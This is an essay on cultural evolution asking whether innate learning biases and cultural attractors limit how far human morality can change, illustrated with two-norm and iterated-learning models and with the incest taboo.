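# Cultural attractors and innate learning biases as limits on moral change

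## What the claim says and where it comes from

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, skills and customs change as people learn them from one another. One hypothesis in this field holds that evolved tendencies in human psychology make some moral rules easier to learn, remember and pass on than others. These tendencies would keep moral change within a limited range, even when the change is fast.

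Moral change can be very fast. Slavery was legal in most of the Americas in 1800, but no country there allowed it by 1900. British gentlemen still fought duels over insults in 1800, but duelling in Britain had died out by about 1850. In many Western countries, opinion about homosexuality changed even faster, within people's own adult lives. Even a century is only about four generations, which is too few for natural selection to rebuild a species' moral psychology, so genetic change did not cause these shifts.

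Moral change may still have limits. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) point out that almost every society on record has rules against killing, assault and incest, and rules in favour of sharing and helping, at least in some circumstances. The details vary enormously. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest and the Yanomamö of South America both have rules about harm, but the Semai forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö accept violence as a way to settle a quarrel and admire displays of fighting spirit. Abolition can likewise be read as a change in whom such rules protected, made by societies that already had them.

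### The terms, applied to spitting at table

A norm is a shared rule about what people must, may or must not do, which members of a group tend to follow and enforce. "Do not spit at table" is a norm in a household whose members mostly follow it and scowl at guests who don't. A norm doesn't need the backing of law, and Sripada and Stich add that people follow norms at least partly as ends in themselves, beyond any reward for doing so. The spitting example is relevant to morality because of an experiment that the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) reports in *Norms with feeling*. Participants distinguished disgusting acts, including spitting at the table, from breaches of mere convention along the same dimensions that people use to distinguish moral wrongs.

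A content bias is a tendency to adopt, remember or pass on an idea because of its content. Spit disgusts people, so a child who hears ten table rules may remember the one about spitting and forget the one about forks. A context bias is a tendency to adopt an idea because of who holds it or how many people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) identifies two context biases as especially important: conformity, which leads people to do as most others around them do, and prestige bias, which leads them to copy successful and high-ranking people.

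A child who simply copies the duke will learn to spit at table if the duke spits. Context biases alone therefore put no limit on what a society can come to think right. Any limit has to come from something that responds to the content of the norm.

A cultural attractor is a form towards which versions of an idea or practice tend to move as it is passed on. Suppose a host asks guests to turn aside before they spit. One child remembers this as "don't spit near people", another as "don't spit at meals", and their own children hear a flat ban. If most learners change the rule in that direction, the flat ban is an attractor. The term describes where versions cluster, not why. The causes of the clustering are called factors of attraction, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some are psychological, some are ecological and some are themselves products of culture. Disgust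 could move table manners towards the ban, and so could carpets or a belief that spit carries disease. The encyclopedia's entry adds that attractors can emerge, change and disappear. An attractor that depends on carpets will disappear when the carpets do, so it is not evidence of a permanent limit on human morality.

Permanent limits on moral change would require an innate bias. This is a learning or emotional tendency that develops in most people without being taught and makes some norms more likely without guaranteeing any. Disgust at other people's bodily fluids is a plausible example. It does not guarantee a norm against spitting at meals, since European diners did so for centuries.

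Researchers disagree about how much of the psychology behind norms is innate in this sense. Sripada and Stich propose two innate mechanisms, one that picks up the norms of the surrounding group and one that stores them and motivates people to obey them and punish violators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses their view alongside that of the psychologist Celia Heyes, who thinks that children start with general-purpose learning and that explicit thought about rules is a "cognitive gadget", a skill like reading that cultural evolution produced. The hypothesis about moral limits could still hold if Heyes is right, because it requires durable biases in what people find disgusting, frightening or memorable, and those could act on norms that people learn through general-purpose learning. It would be less plausible if culture could also change the biases themselves.

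### From Westermarck to the 1980s

The oldest part of the idea is that moral rules can come from feelings. In 1891 the Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck argued that people who grow up together feel a sexual aversion to one another, and that this aversion gives rise to the incest taboo. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett later studied how stories change as people pass them on. In *Remembering* (1932) he had one person reproduce a story from memory, gave that version to the next person, and so on, a method now called a transmission chain. When his English readers retold a Native American tale, they dropped strange details or turned them into something familiar. In 1978 the biologist E. O. Wilson tied culture to genes. "The genes hold culture on a leash", he wrote, in a passage that Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind* quotes at length. He said the leash was very long, but that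 values would inevitably be constrained according to their effects on the human gene pool. He and Charles Lumsden later described the mechanism as "epigenetic rules", inherited regularities in perception, memory and emotion that make some cultural choices far more likely than others.

In Wilson's version, whether values last ultimately depends on how they affect reproduction. The two research programmes that took shape in the 1980s do not need this assumption, because a rule can spread by being memorable whether or not it helps anyone to raise children. In a 1984 lecture, the French anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed an "epidemiology of representations", which would study why some ideas spread and last in a population while others die out, as epidemiologists do for diseases. He added the notion of attractors in *Explaining Culture* (1996). In the United States, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson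 adapted the mathematics of population genetics to learning in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), with separate models for learners who favour certain content, those who follow the majority and those who follow prestigious people.

### Selection or reconstruction

Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, call the two programmes by their nicknames, the Californian school for Boyd and Richerson's and the Parisian school for Sperber's. The schools disagree about what happens when one person learns from another. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, illustrate the disagreement with baby names and Cinderella. Parents choose a name from those already in use and copy it exactly, so the main thing to explain is which names they choose. Nobody retells Cinderella word for word,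 and the story lasts because each teller rebuilds it around the same few elements, such as the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother.

Boyd and Richerson would begin the history of the spitting rule with several versions in circulation. One household bans spitting over the table, another bans it at meals altogether, and a third does not care. Learners compare the versions and more of them adopt the ban, which spreads without changing. Sperber would begin with a learner who hears one version and produces a slightly different one. In his account, the ban spreads because people keep turning other rules into it. *Cultural Attractors* (Sperber 2011) suggests that the attractor should at least supplement Richard Dawkins's "meme", a unit of culture that replicates and undergoes selection.

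The difference between selection and reconstruction matters more for the limits of moral change than researchers tend to notice. Selection works only when people have variants to choose between. If every household in a valley held the same unappealing norm and copied it faithfully, a content bias would have no effect, and the norm could last indefinitely. Under reconstruction, each learner would alter the norm a little, and it would wear away even if nobody in the valley knew of an alternative. So the more moral learning works by reconstruction, as retelling Cinderella does, the stronger the case that some moralities cannot last.

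The contrast is partly one of emphasis. Boyd and Richerson's book already described "guided variation", in which people modify what they have learned in a consistent direction before passing it on. Acerbi and Mesoudi see no difference between this and attraction in the narrow sense, which covers only the reshaping of ideas as people pass them on. They also object, with some justice, that Sperber and his colleagues use "attraction" for every directional change in culture, including selection, so that the word means little more than what Boyd and Richerson already called cultural evolution. Joseph Henrich and Boyd concluded from a model in 2002 that selection alone determines the outcome when both forces act. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic, and that both forces matter if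 attraction is probabilistic. In a discussion on Cognition and Culture's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, Sperber called the issue a matter of degree, with different answers for different items.

Whether even a single item is passed on intact can depend on how closely one looks. Acerbi and Mesoudi observe that the plot of Cinderella passes from teller to teller nearly intact while the sentences do not. Norms are similar. "Keep your bodily fluids away from other people's food" may persist for centuries while the specific rules about napkins, basins and handkerchiefs change. Claims that morality has a limited range are usually about general norms rather than specific rules, and their defenders should say which level they mean. Otherwise any change can count as movement within the range.

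### Impossible, unstable or unlikely

People who say that human nature limits morality may mean that some moralities are impossible for human beings, that some can be imposed but will not last, or only that some are less likely than others. In one of the Tanner Lectures, Wilson proposed stepping back from particular cultures and treating human social behaviours as a frequency distribution. In those terms, impossible moralities have a frequency of zero under any conditions, unstable ones appear only while something sustains them, and unlikely ones fall in a thin tail of the distribution.

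Sripada and Stich offer a useful null hypothesis for sorting these claims, the Pac-Man thesis, named after the video-game character that eats everything near it. It holds that a child acquires all the norms of the surrounding culture and no others, without preferring any of them. The thesis could fail because some norms are innate and would appear even in a child whose elders lacked them. Sripada and Stich doubt this, since such norms should be universal and even the best candidate, the ban on incest within the nuclear family, has exceptions. The thesis could also fail because children can learn only a restricted set of norms, which would make some moralities strictly impossible. Noam Chomsky argued similarly that children can learn only certain kinds of language.

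The best evidence that a norm cannot be learned would be people who grow up among its consistent, sincere practitioners and still fail to acquire it. A norm's absence from the ethnographic record is much weaker evidence, since people may just never have had a reason to try it. A norm can also be absent because no group could survive following it. A people that required the killing of every infant would vanish in a generation, however easy the rule was to learn. Wording can also make a norm look universal. "Murder is wrong" holds everywhere because "murder" means wrongful killing, so Sripada and Stich insist on describing norms in neutral terms, such as who may kill whom and when. If even one society held a norm for a few generations, that would refute the claim that it cannot be learned.

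The claim about instability concerns what happens to a norm after its founders and enforcers have gone. A determined sect leader could probably get members to spit into one another's cups before drinking. If the claim is right, the practice would shrink to a token gesture or lapse once supervision relaxed, and the same would happen to similar rules in unrelated sects. Supporting the claim would require tracking disgusting norms over time, preferably through a change in enforcement, and comparing them with norms that were equally new and demanding but not disgusting.

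Punishment and sincere belief may keep even an odd norm stable, which is a serious difficulty for the claim. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites work by Boyd and Richerson among arguments that punishment is crucial to keeping a group's norms stable, and people can punish violations of an odd norm as well as violations of a sensible one. If Sripada and Stich are right that people come to value the norms they absorb as ends in themselves, and that children turn against rule-breakers without being taught to, then grandchildren may sincerely hold a rule that was forced on their grandparents. A morality is unstable in the required sense only if the pull of content is stronger than these effects.

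The weakest claim has the most direct support. Sripada and Stich hold that copying errors tend to survive when they make a norm more attractive and to disappear when they make it less so. They call the resulting pressures "Sperberian biases". Each bias is usually weak and may make no difference in most episodes of learning, but the effects add up across a population and over time. Their example is etiquette, where Nichols found, in *On the Genealogy of Norms*, that sixteenth-century rules against disgusting actions were much more likely to survive than other rules of the same period. Testing the claim requires this kind of comparison, between norms that start from the same place but differ in content and in whether they survive. Recurrence across societies is also evidence, once one has allowed for common ancestry, borrowing and shared practical problems. For example, every group has to keep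 its members from killing each other, regardless of which norms they find easy to remember.

The anthropological record shows recurrent themes with variable rules and scattered exceptions, as one would expect if some moralities were unlikely. It gives little support to the idea that they are impossible. Whether they are unstable is harder to judge, because a survey of societies at one moment does not show which exceptions will last. Yet the instability claim matters most if the human moral range means the set of moral systems that human groups have held or could stably hold. Over enough time, it also becomes hard to separate from the weakest claim, that some moralities are unlikely, since a small bias acting for thirty generations may have the same effect as a strong one acting for two.

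All of this assumes that the learners are human. An AI system trained on human writing learns norms from text that human biases have already shaped, but it has never felt disgust and did not learn its norms as a child does. Such systems now produce and pass on a growing amount of culture, a development Perez and colleagues call "machine culture". They may inherit the human attractors from the text, or they may have attractors of their own. If innate biases have helped keep human moralities within their range, it is unclear whether a learner without those biases would stay within it, especially once it begins to learn from other AI systems.

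## Formal models of how small biases shape a culture

We can partly calculate how far, and how quickly, a weak bias can move a society when it acts in every generation.

### A model with two norms

Suppose that everyone in a valley holds one of two norms. Norm A bans spitting at meals, while norm B allows spitting under the table but not across it. Each child learns from one randomly chosen adult. A child who learns from an adult with norm A ends up with B with probability *a*, and one who learns from an adult with norm B ends up with A with probability *b*. If disgust makes the flat ban easier to remember, *b* will be larger than *a*.

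Let *p* be the share of people who hold A. In the next generation, the holders of A are the children who heard A and kept it, plus the children who heard B and switched:

next *p* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

The share stops changing when equal numbers of children switch in each direction, so that *ap* = *b*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the long-run share of A:

long-run *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

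Subtracting this long-run share from both sides of the first equation shows that the gap between the valley's current share and its long-run share shrinks each generation to (1 − *a* − *b*) times its previous size.

The table compares three pairs of values, in each case for a valley where nobody holds A at the start.

| *a* | *b* | Long-run share of A | Gap multiplied each generation by | Share after 1 generation | After 4 | After 10 |
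|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.9 | 8% | 28% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.5 | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.9 | 5% | 17% | 33% |

The final split depends only on the bias, meaning the ratio of *b* to *a*. When *b* is four times *a*, the ban ends up with 80% of the valley, and when they are equal, the valley ends up evenly split. Raising both probabilities without changing their ratio only makes the valley reach that split sooner.

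This is why fast moral change can still have limits. In the valley with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the ban spreads from nobody to 70% of the population in three generations, then levels off at 80% without becoming universal. Families keep switching in both directions after that, but the total stays the same.

The claims that some moralities are impossible, unstable or unlikely correspond to different values of *a* and *b*. Norm B is unlikely if it keeps only a small share in the long run. It is unstable if many children abandon it (*b* is high) and almost nobody comes back to it (*a* is close to zero). It is impossible if no child can learn it (*b* = 1 and *a* = 0). If children absorbed whatever norms surrounded them, as in Sripada and Stich's Pac-Man thesis, both probabilities would be zero and the valley would keep its original mixture of norms forever.

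The model is a weak argument for permanent limits because its two probabilities cover everything that makes a child switch, including sermons, laws and carpets as well as disgust. If a campaign in favour of spitting cut *b* from 0.08 to 0.02, the long-run share of the ban would fall from 80% to 50%. Human nature sets a lasting limit only if some part of the ratio stays fixed whatever people do to the rest.

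### Learning from learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive the same two formulas for a choice between two languages. They also calculate the switching probabilities from a theory of how people learn. They study iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of a previous learner. A child hears some sentences, guesses the language behind them, and later produces the sentences that the next child learns from.

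The learners in their model follow Bayes' rule. Each begins with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each language before hearing anything. The learner then multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability that a speaker of that language would have produced the sentences heard. It rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. A language with a low prior probability can still end up with the highest posterior probability, but the learner needs more evidence for it.

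Bayes' rule does not determine which language the learner adopts. Learners may sample, so that a language with a posterior probability of 70% has a 70% chance of being adopted. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if learners sample, the probability that a learner holds a given language converges to that language's prior probability. Neither the starting language nor the amount of data each learner receives makes a difference in the long run.

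To prove this, suppose the probability that a teacher holds each language already matches the learners' prior. Learners then hear each possible set of sentences exactly as often as their prior leads them to expect. Averaged over all those sets, the posterior probabilities equal the prior ones, so the learners' languages have the same distribution as their teachers'. Once the distribution of languages matches the prior, it stays there. If any language can eventually give way to any other, and the chain does not simply alternate between them, it will converge to this distribution from any starting point, by standard results on random processes. Informally, the prior determines the outcome because every learner applies it again, while the first teacher's sentences enter the chain only once.

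One of their numerical examples can be restated for norms. Before seeing any behaviour, a child thinks norm A is 60% likely. The child then sees one adult act once. On half of all occasions the two norms require the same behaviour, so the child learns nothing. On the other half, adults follow their own norm 95% of the time. For children who sample, *b* = 0.36 and *a* = 0.24. The long-run share of A matches the prior of 60%, and the gap between the current share and 60% shrinks by more than half in each generation.

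The result changes if learners always adopt the more probable norm. When the occasion is uninformative, they choose A every time, rather than 60% of the time as they would by sampling. Now *b* is 0.525 and *a* is 0.025, so about 95% of the population ends up with A. The outcome is the same for any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of A.

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a conference paper by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, shows how much cultural transmission can amplify a small bias. Each language in their model assigns four meanings to any of four classes, much as verbs take different endings, which makes 256 possible languages. The learners slightly prefer regularity, so each of the four completely regular languages, which put all the meanings in one class, has a prior probability about 1.7 times that of a completely irregular one. Together, these four make up about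 2% of the prior. When learners hear three examples and choose the most probable language, the regular languages' share rises to about 84% in the long run. With ten examples, it rises to 58%.

Scarce evidence has this effect because learners rely on the prior in more cases, and it always biases them in the same direction. In a further simulation, Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others and found that irregular forms survived best in the common ones, as they do in English verbs. The same might be true of norms. A child may attend only a few funerals but eats hundreds of meals a year, so an odd rule about meals should survive longer than an equally odd rule about burial.

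If moral learning works like this, a norm can be almost universal without any strong instinct behind it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* draws this conclusion for grammar, where weak biases may be enough to produce rules with almost no exceptions. But in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) conclude from experiments and a model that the relation between learners' biases and the languages they end up with is not straightforward. It is also unclear whether people who learn norms behave more like samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish justify sampling partly by citing the many experiments in which people match their choices to probabilities instead of always picking the most likely option.

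The prior need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish define it as everything that affects how readily a learner arrives at a hypothesis, including memory limits and knowledge from other parts of life. *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating iterated learning, lists culturally acquired expectations among the possible priors. Convergence to a prior therefore limits moral change only to the extent that culture cannot alter the prior.

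The theorem depends on several other assumptions, and some of them fit moral life badly. In the model, all learners share one prior. According to work by Navarro and colleagues, described in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, the people with the strongest biases have a disproportionate effect on the outcome when priors differ. Learners in the model also know how often their teachers make mistakes. Each learner has a single teacher or, in the version for large populations, learns from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, all equally likely to be chosen. Finally, all the evidence comes from other people, whereas people in a valley that adopted a norm against storing grain would learn from the next famine as well as from their elders.

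Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, advise modellers to check whether an explanation still holds when they weaken its idealised assumptions. For moral norms, the most doubtful assumption is that children give equal weight to every adult they learn from, because people imitate successful people and follow the majority.

### What selection can and cannot do

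*On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) models people who are drawn to certain beliefs. In its first model, each person's belief is a number between 0 and 1, with an attractor at each end. In one example, 0 is the belief that the moon is a conscious being with moods and intentions, and 1 is the belief that it is a big rock. People find it hard to hold on to beliefs in between, such as that the moon is a rock only at weekends. A learner who observes someone on one side of a threshold infers a belief closer to that side's attractor than the one that person holds. Learners also prefer to copy people with higher numbers, perhaps because those people are more successful.

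In one simulation of 200 people, attraction was strong and selection weak. At every step, learners moved half the remaining distance towards the nearer attractor, either 0 or 1, while a person at 1 was only 5% more likely to be copied than a person at 0. The population soon split into two clusters, one at each attractor. After that, attraction no longer changed anyone's belief, and the small advantage in being copied gradually brought everybody to 1. At that rate, the favoured belief takes about a hundred steps to spread from 40% of the population to 99%.

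Henrich and Boyd found that when there are several strong attractors, selection determines which one a population ends up at. Sperber had argued instead that strong attractors would overwhelm selection. Henrich and Boyd also found that the stronger the attractors are, the more beliefs behave like the discrete, faithfully copied units that Sperber's school rejects.

Selection determines the final outcome in this model because no learner ever crosses the threshold. A child whose teacher is near 0 always ends up even closer to 0. Claidière and Sperber objected to this determinism. If attraction is only probabilistic, some learners will cross. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell 2017) describes one of their models, in which people have one of thirty-one possible smoking habits, from no cigarettes a day to thirty. Members of each new cohort choose someone older to learn from, and the model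 treats that choice separately from how they then respond to the person's example.

In the two-norm model, even a little switching between norms can greatly change the outcome. When *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.08, learning favours the ban on spitting. Suppose, however, that prestigious people prefer to spit under the table, which makes each holder of norm B 5% more likely to attract a learner. If children never switched norms, everyone in the valley would eventually hold B. With switching, B settles at about 29%, compared with 20% when everyone has equal prestige. If holders of B are 50% more likely to attract learners, B settles at about 77%. The outcome therefore depends on both prestige and switching, as Claidière and Sperber argued.

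There is also a limit to how far prestige can spread B. Even if every child in the valley chose to learn from a holder of B, 8% of them would still adopt the ban, so B could never exceed 92%. With *b* = 0.4, it could never exceed 60%. Prestige can move a society far from where its learning biases would leave it, but less far when the norm is harder to learn. Acerbi makes a similar point on his web page *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, saying that in some of his models stable individual tendencies override the forces of social learning.

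Conformity is a more serious objection to the idea that biases eventually prevail. The ceiling exists because each child learns from one adult and cannot correct a mistake. In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, each learner observes several people and adopts the norm that seems most common among them. Learners misjudge any one person 20% of the time, so if they observed only one person, the population would quickly drift to an even split. If they observe ten, the errors mostly cancel out, and when everyone in the population holds the same norm, only about 2% of learners adopt the other one. The population then has two stable states, each with nearly everyone holding the same norm, so two societies with the same environment and psychology can stay different indefinitely.

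Henrich and Boyd made mistakes equally likely in both directions, but mistakes can also be biased. Suppose that nobody in a large valley holds a certain ban, that children observe ten adults and follow the apparent majority, and that a coin toss settles ties. If children mistake a non-holder for a holder 40% of the time, and make the opposite mistake 10% of the time, the ban spreads to 27% of the valley in one generation, then to 58%, 89% and 99%. If the two rates are 8% and 2%, the share of people who hold the ban never reaches one in a thousand, even though the ratio between the rates is still four to one. When each child learned from one adult, the smaller bias eventually spread the ban as widely as the larger one did, but it does not when children follow the majority.

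Where people conform, a weak bias may fail to establish the norm it favours, however long it acts, until a disturbance such as a migration, a war or a change in who has prestige brings that norm close to a majority. Conformity then keeps the new norm in place as firmly as it kept the old one.

Together, these models suggest that biases largely fix the options and social forces determine which of them a community adopts. Henrich and Boyd give an example about fairness. In Illinois, H. Peyton Young and Mary Burke found that the great majority of contracts between landowners and the farmers who work their land split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favour. Contracts hardly vary within a community, even though the quality of the land varies a good deal. Henrich and Boyd suggest that people find simple ratios easy to grasp and remember, which would explain why nobody settles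 on 1.38 to 3.13, but not why one community divides the crop equally and another divides it two to one.

Attraction may also help to keep the options distinct. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. Students who know the word will write it correctly without thinking, whereas if they only copied, the mistake would pass into their notes and then to others. A child who hears a garbled version of a familiar kind of rule may repair it in the same way, so that copying errors do not accumulate.

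How much this division of labour restricts morality depends on how many attractors there are and how far apart they lie. Formal models cannot establish how many there are. If human psychology offered only two stable ways of treating strangers, history could make little difference. There would be much more room for change with two hundred, and if some of those would horrify almost anyone alive today, the fact that the range is limited would not be very reassuring.

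### Whether "attractor" explains anything

Calling the ban on spitting an attractor doesn't explain why it spread if the only evidence that it was an attractor is that it spread. Critics have reason to worry that much talk of attractors is circular in this way. Sperber accepts the logical point. In a passage that Buskell quotes, he calls an attractor "an abstract, statistical construct" and says that to name one is to describe what needs explaining.

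Buskell adds that researchers have used "attractor" in four senses. It may mean a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which versions cluster, a version that is becoming more common, or an equilibrium at which the population settles. He argues that something can be an attractor in one sense but not in another, and the two-norm model supports this. With *a* = *b* = 0.05, a norm that starts at 10% becomes more common in every generation, although learners have no bias towards it. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.08, a norm that starts at 95% declines, although learners are biased in its favour. Under conformity, a population can settle on a norm that learners are biased against.

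Of the four senses, only a pattern in how individuals change what they learn could support a claim about the limits of morality. The other three describe what happened to a population, which could have resulted from prestige, conformity or chance.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers can measure the bias in one place and predict the outcome in another. Linguists already do this. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik explain, languages seem to have no simple word that works like "some" or "every" but means "an even number of". One possible reason is that such a word would be hard to learn, which can be tested by teaching an invented word to people or computer models, without using data from existing languages. For norms, a similar test would give people rules that differ only in content and count how often each turns into the other. Transmission chain experiments do this with human participants,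 and researchers have begun to measure attractors in language models in a similar way.

Surveys of existing norms cannot replace such measurements. Even in the simplest model, a norm's share can be used to calculate only the ratio of *b* to *a*, and only if the society has finished changing. If learners choose the most probable option, a 95% majority is compatible with either an overwhelming preference or hardly any.

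### Norms imposed by force

All these models assume that learners take up norms from the people around them more or less freely, and a number of critics think this is the wrong starting point. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, traces the objection to the anthropologist William Durham, who complained in 1991 that Boyd and Richerson's approach rested on a "radical individualism" and overlooked how often some people impose culture on others. In 2005 Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued that an idea's success often depends on the power behind it. A ruler can impose a practice by decree even if it isn't memorable.

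Cofnas pushes this further for morality than for the rest of culture. He relies on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that majority coalitions controlled human bands from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, hundreds of thousands of years ago, and deliberately shaped their norms for the common good. If so, people originally adopted moral norms out of obedience rather than by copying whoever or whatever appealed to them. Cofnas concludes that cultural evolutionary models of morality start from false premises. He does not think the objection undermines such models outside morality.

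The two-norm model can easily represent some kinds of power. In the valley with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, if a lord converted every household to norm B and then lost interest, the ban would return to 40% of the population in one generation and 75% in four. To keep B at 90%, he would have to hold *b* down to about 0.011, preventing about 389 switches among every thousand children who learn from holders of B. If learning favoured neither norm, with *a* and *b* both at 0.1, he would have to prevent only about 89. Power can keep a society at almost any mix of the two norms, but working against a strong bias takes more effort, which must continue in every generation.

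The objection is stronger when power combines with conformity. If the bias against B is weak and children follow the majority, the lord has to convert the valley only once. The norm would persist even if his grandchildren lost the estate, because nobody would grow up among enough people who held the ban to think it normal. A brief use of force could then have permanent effects that learning biases would not undo.

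Cofnas holds that in theory there are few constraints on the norms people can impose on one another, but that norms which frustrate many people's evolved impulses are less stable because they are more likely to provoke resistance. He also thinks biology affects the content of morality mainly by shaping what the makers and enforcers of norms want. Even a coalition that imposes its will on a band is made up of people who dislike pain and hunger and care about their children.

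This concession leaves room for a limited moral range, but through a different mechanism. In the models, a norm fails because children misremember it or find it hard to believe, whereas Cofnas thinks it fails because adults who understand it are unwilling to live under it. Unlike memory, resistance also depends on how many people the norm frustrates and how much power they have. A norm that frustrates nearly everyone, such as a ban on raising one's own children, would face opposition in nearly every household. A norm that burdens only a weak minority could last for a very long time, because it frustrates few people who can do anything about it.

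## How an innate bias could become a moral norm, and the test case of incest

Something in human psychology must make a failing norm harder to hold than its rivals, whether it fails because children misremember it or because adults refuse to live under it. Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, described three forms this innate structure might take: fixed rules, principles with adjustable settings, and biases. Each predicts a different pattern of variation between societies.

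### Rules, settings or biases

A fixed innate rule should take the same form in every society. Even the ban on incest, the most likely candidate for such a rule, varies in which relatives it covers. The Bedouin of the Arabian Peninsula encourage first cousins to marry (Dale 2022, *The evolution of moral belief*), while some peoples count marriage with anyone in the same tribal unit as incest. An innate rule could therefore cover the nuclear family at most.

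Chomsky's account of language suggests a looser arrangement. Every child starts with the same grammatical principles, but some of these contain a switch, called a parameter, and the speech the child hears sets it. One switch might put verbs before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. A moral equivalent would be an innate ban on harming members of a protected group, where membership depends on the culture. Societies could then differ only in their settings. With ten two-way switches there would be 1,024 possible moralities, and no child could learn any other.

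Sripada and Stich cite several theorists who favour this approach, and experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues that suggest universal constraints on norms about harm. They are less sure how to interpret the anthropologist Alan Fiske's proposal that all social exchange follows four patterns: sharing in common, keeping things equal, deferring to rank and trading at a price. These might limit which norms people can learn, or they might be psychological structures of some other kind.

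An innate bias only makes some norms more likely, so we would expect the ethnographic record to show recurrent themes with varying details and scattered exceptions, as it does. Sripada argued that incest norms fit the innate bias model best.

The model has an unfair advantage, though, because it rules out much less than a theory of principles and parameters does. One well-documented norm from outside the permitted settings would refute such a theory, whereas no single society can refute a claim about a bias. Dale tries to describe the evidence that would count against one. If one culture's taboos concerned food, sex and clothing, another's concerned the colour teal, the hair of the left eyebrow and the angle of the feet, and most cultures differed this much, there would be no reason to believe in innate biases about food, sex or clothing. A taboo that only related cultures share, such as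 the rule in many Australian Aboriginal societies against being alone with one's mother-in-law, is not evidence of a bias either. If norms about respecting elders were identical everywhere, down to the details, Dale would doubt that a bias alone explained them.

These conditions exclude only the extremes, so the model can accommodate a great deal. Dale suggests, for example, that people may have a bias against harming members of their own group and that culture decides who belongs. Such a bias would fit a society that protects only its own clan, one that permits violence against women or disabled people, and one that tries to protect everyone. The bias is also hard to distinguish from a principle with one switch.

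How far morality can change depends on which model is right. Fixed rules and switches would make some moralities impossible, while biases would only make them unlikely, or unstable if the biases were strong.

### From a feeling to a rule

An innate bias gives people a feeling about an act, but a norm is a rule about it, so the bias cannot produce a norm on its own. Dale therefore adds a general capacity for acquiring norms, much like the one that Sripada and Stich propose. This capacity works on any content, so the same child can learn that people should not drink alcohol before they are twenty-one, skate the wrong way round the rink or sleep with their relatives.

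This capacity develops early. According to Sripada and Stich, children between three and five already know some rules about what people ought to do and can distinguish them from other social rules. In a study of fifteen small-scale societies, much of the variation in adults' norms of fairness and cooperation was already present in children by age nine. Children seem to learn norms partly from explicit instruction. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards analysed records from a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that children who broke rules often heard the rule stated, along with commands and threats.

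A bias can then affect which rules children notice, accept, remember and teach. Suppose a village has one rule against brothers and sisters marrying and another against their eating from the same pot. A girl who has never wanted to marry her brother will accept the first rule easily. She may resent the second, forget it when she is hungry and never teach it to her children. In the two-norm model, such differences would appear as a gap between the two switching probabilities, and the gap's effect builds up over generations.

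This leaves open where the first version of a rule comes from. Sripada's definition covers any innate structure that favours either the emergence of a norm or its propagation. An aversion to incest might lead people to invent a rule against it. Or people might invent the rule for another reason, such as gaining allies by marrying outside the family, and the aversion might only help the rule to last. Much of the argument about incest depends on which of these two claims is being made.

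Nichols's theory of affective resonance is mainly about how norms propagate. He holds that a norm is more likely to survive if it forbids something people are already disposed to find upsetting, and he supports this with his study of old etiquette books. Dale considers the theory very similar to the model of innate biases. For Nichols the biases are emotions, so the bias against incest would be disgust at the thought of sex with a relative. Dale also wants to include preferences, aversions, likes and dislikes that may not be emotional, although he expects most biases to have a large emotional component.

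The broader version covers more cases but is harder to test. Psychologists can measure how much an act disgusts people without asking about any norm, and then check whether norms against disgusting acts last longer. But if a bias can be any kind of liking or disliking, researchers may be tempted to infer it from the norm it is supposed to explain. Critics find the same circularity in explanations that appeal to attractors.

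The biases Dale proposes are also simpler than the tendencies that some philosophers attribute to evolution. Sharon Street argues that natural selection gave people basic evaluative tendencies, so that a favour from a neighbour seems to call for one in return. In Dale's view, evolution supplied only a warm feeling towards the neighbour, which culture then turned into a duty. He argues that natural selection produces traits that are just good enough, such as the single pipe humans use for both breathing and eating, so it is unlikely to have built moral content into the mind where a feeling would do. This argument is weak, since a warm feeling may not be good enough if people often have it without acting on it.

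Dale has a better example in meat taboos. Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete looked at food taboos in 78 cultures and found that meat was by far the most likely food to be taboo. Disgust at spoilage does not explain this pattern, because all rotten food is disgusting. Dale infers a specific bias against meat, which is especially likely to carry disease. Culture determines which meat a society avoids and whether its members consider eating that meat a grave wrong or a matter of taste.

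### Do people avoid those they grew up with?

Westermarck's hypothesis about incest is a good test because it connects a particular feeling, aversion to incest, to a particular norm, the taboo against it. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, separate the aversion from Westermarck's further claim that it gave rise to the taboo. The aversion could be real even if the taboo came from somewhere else.

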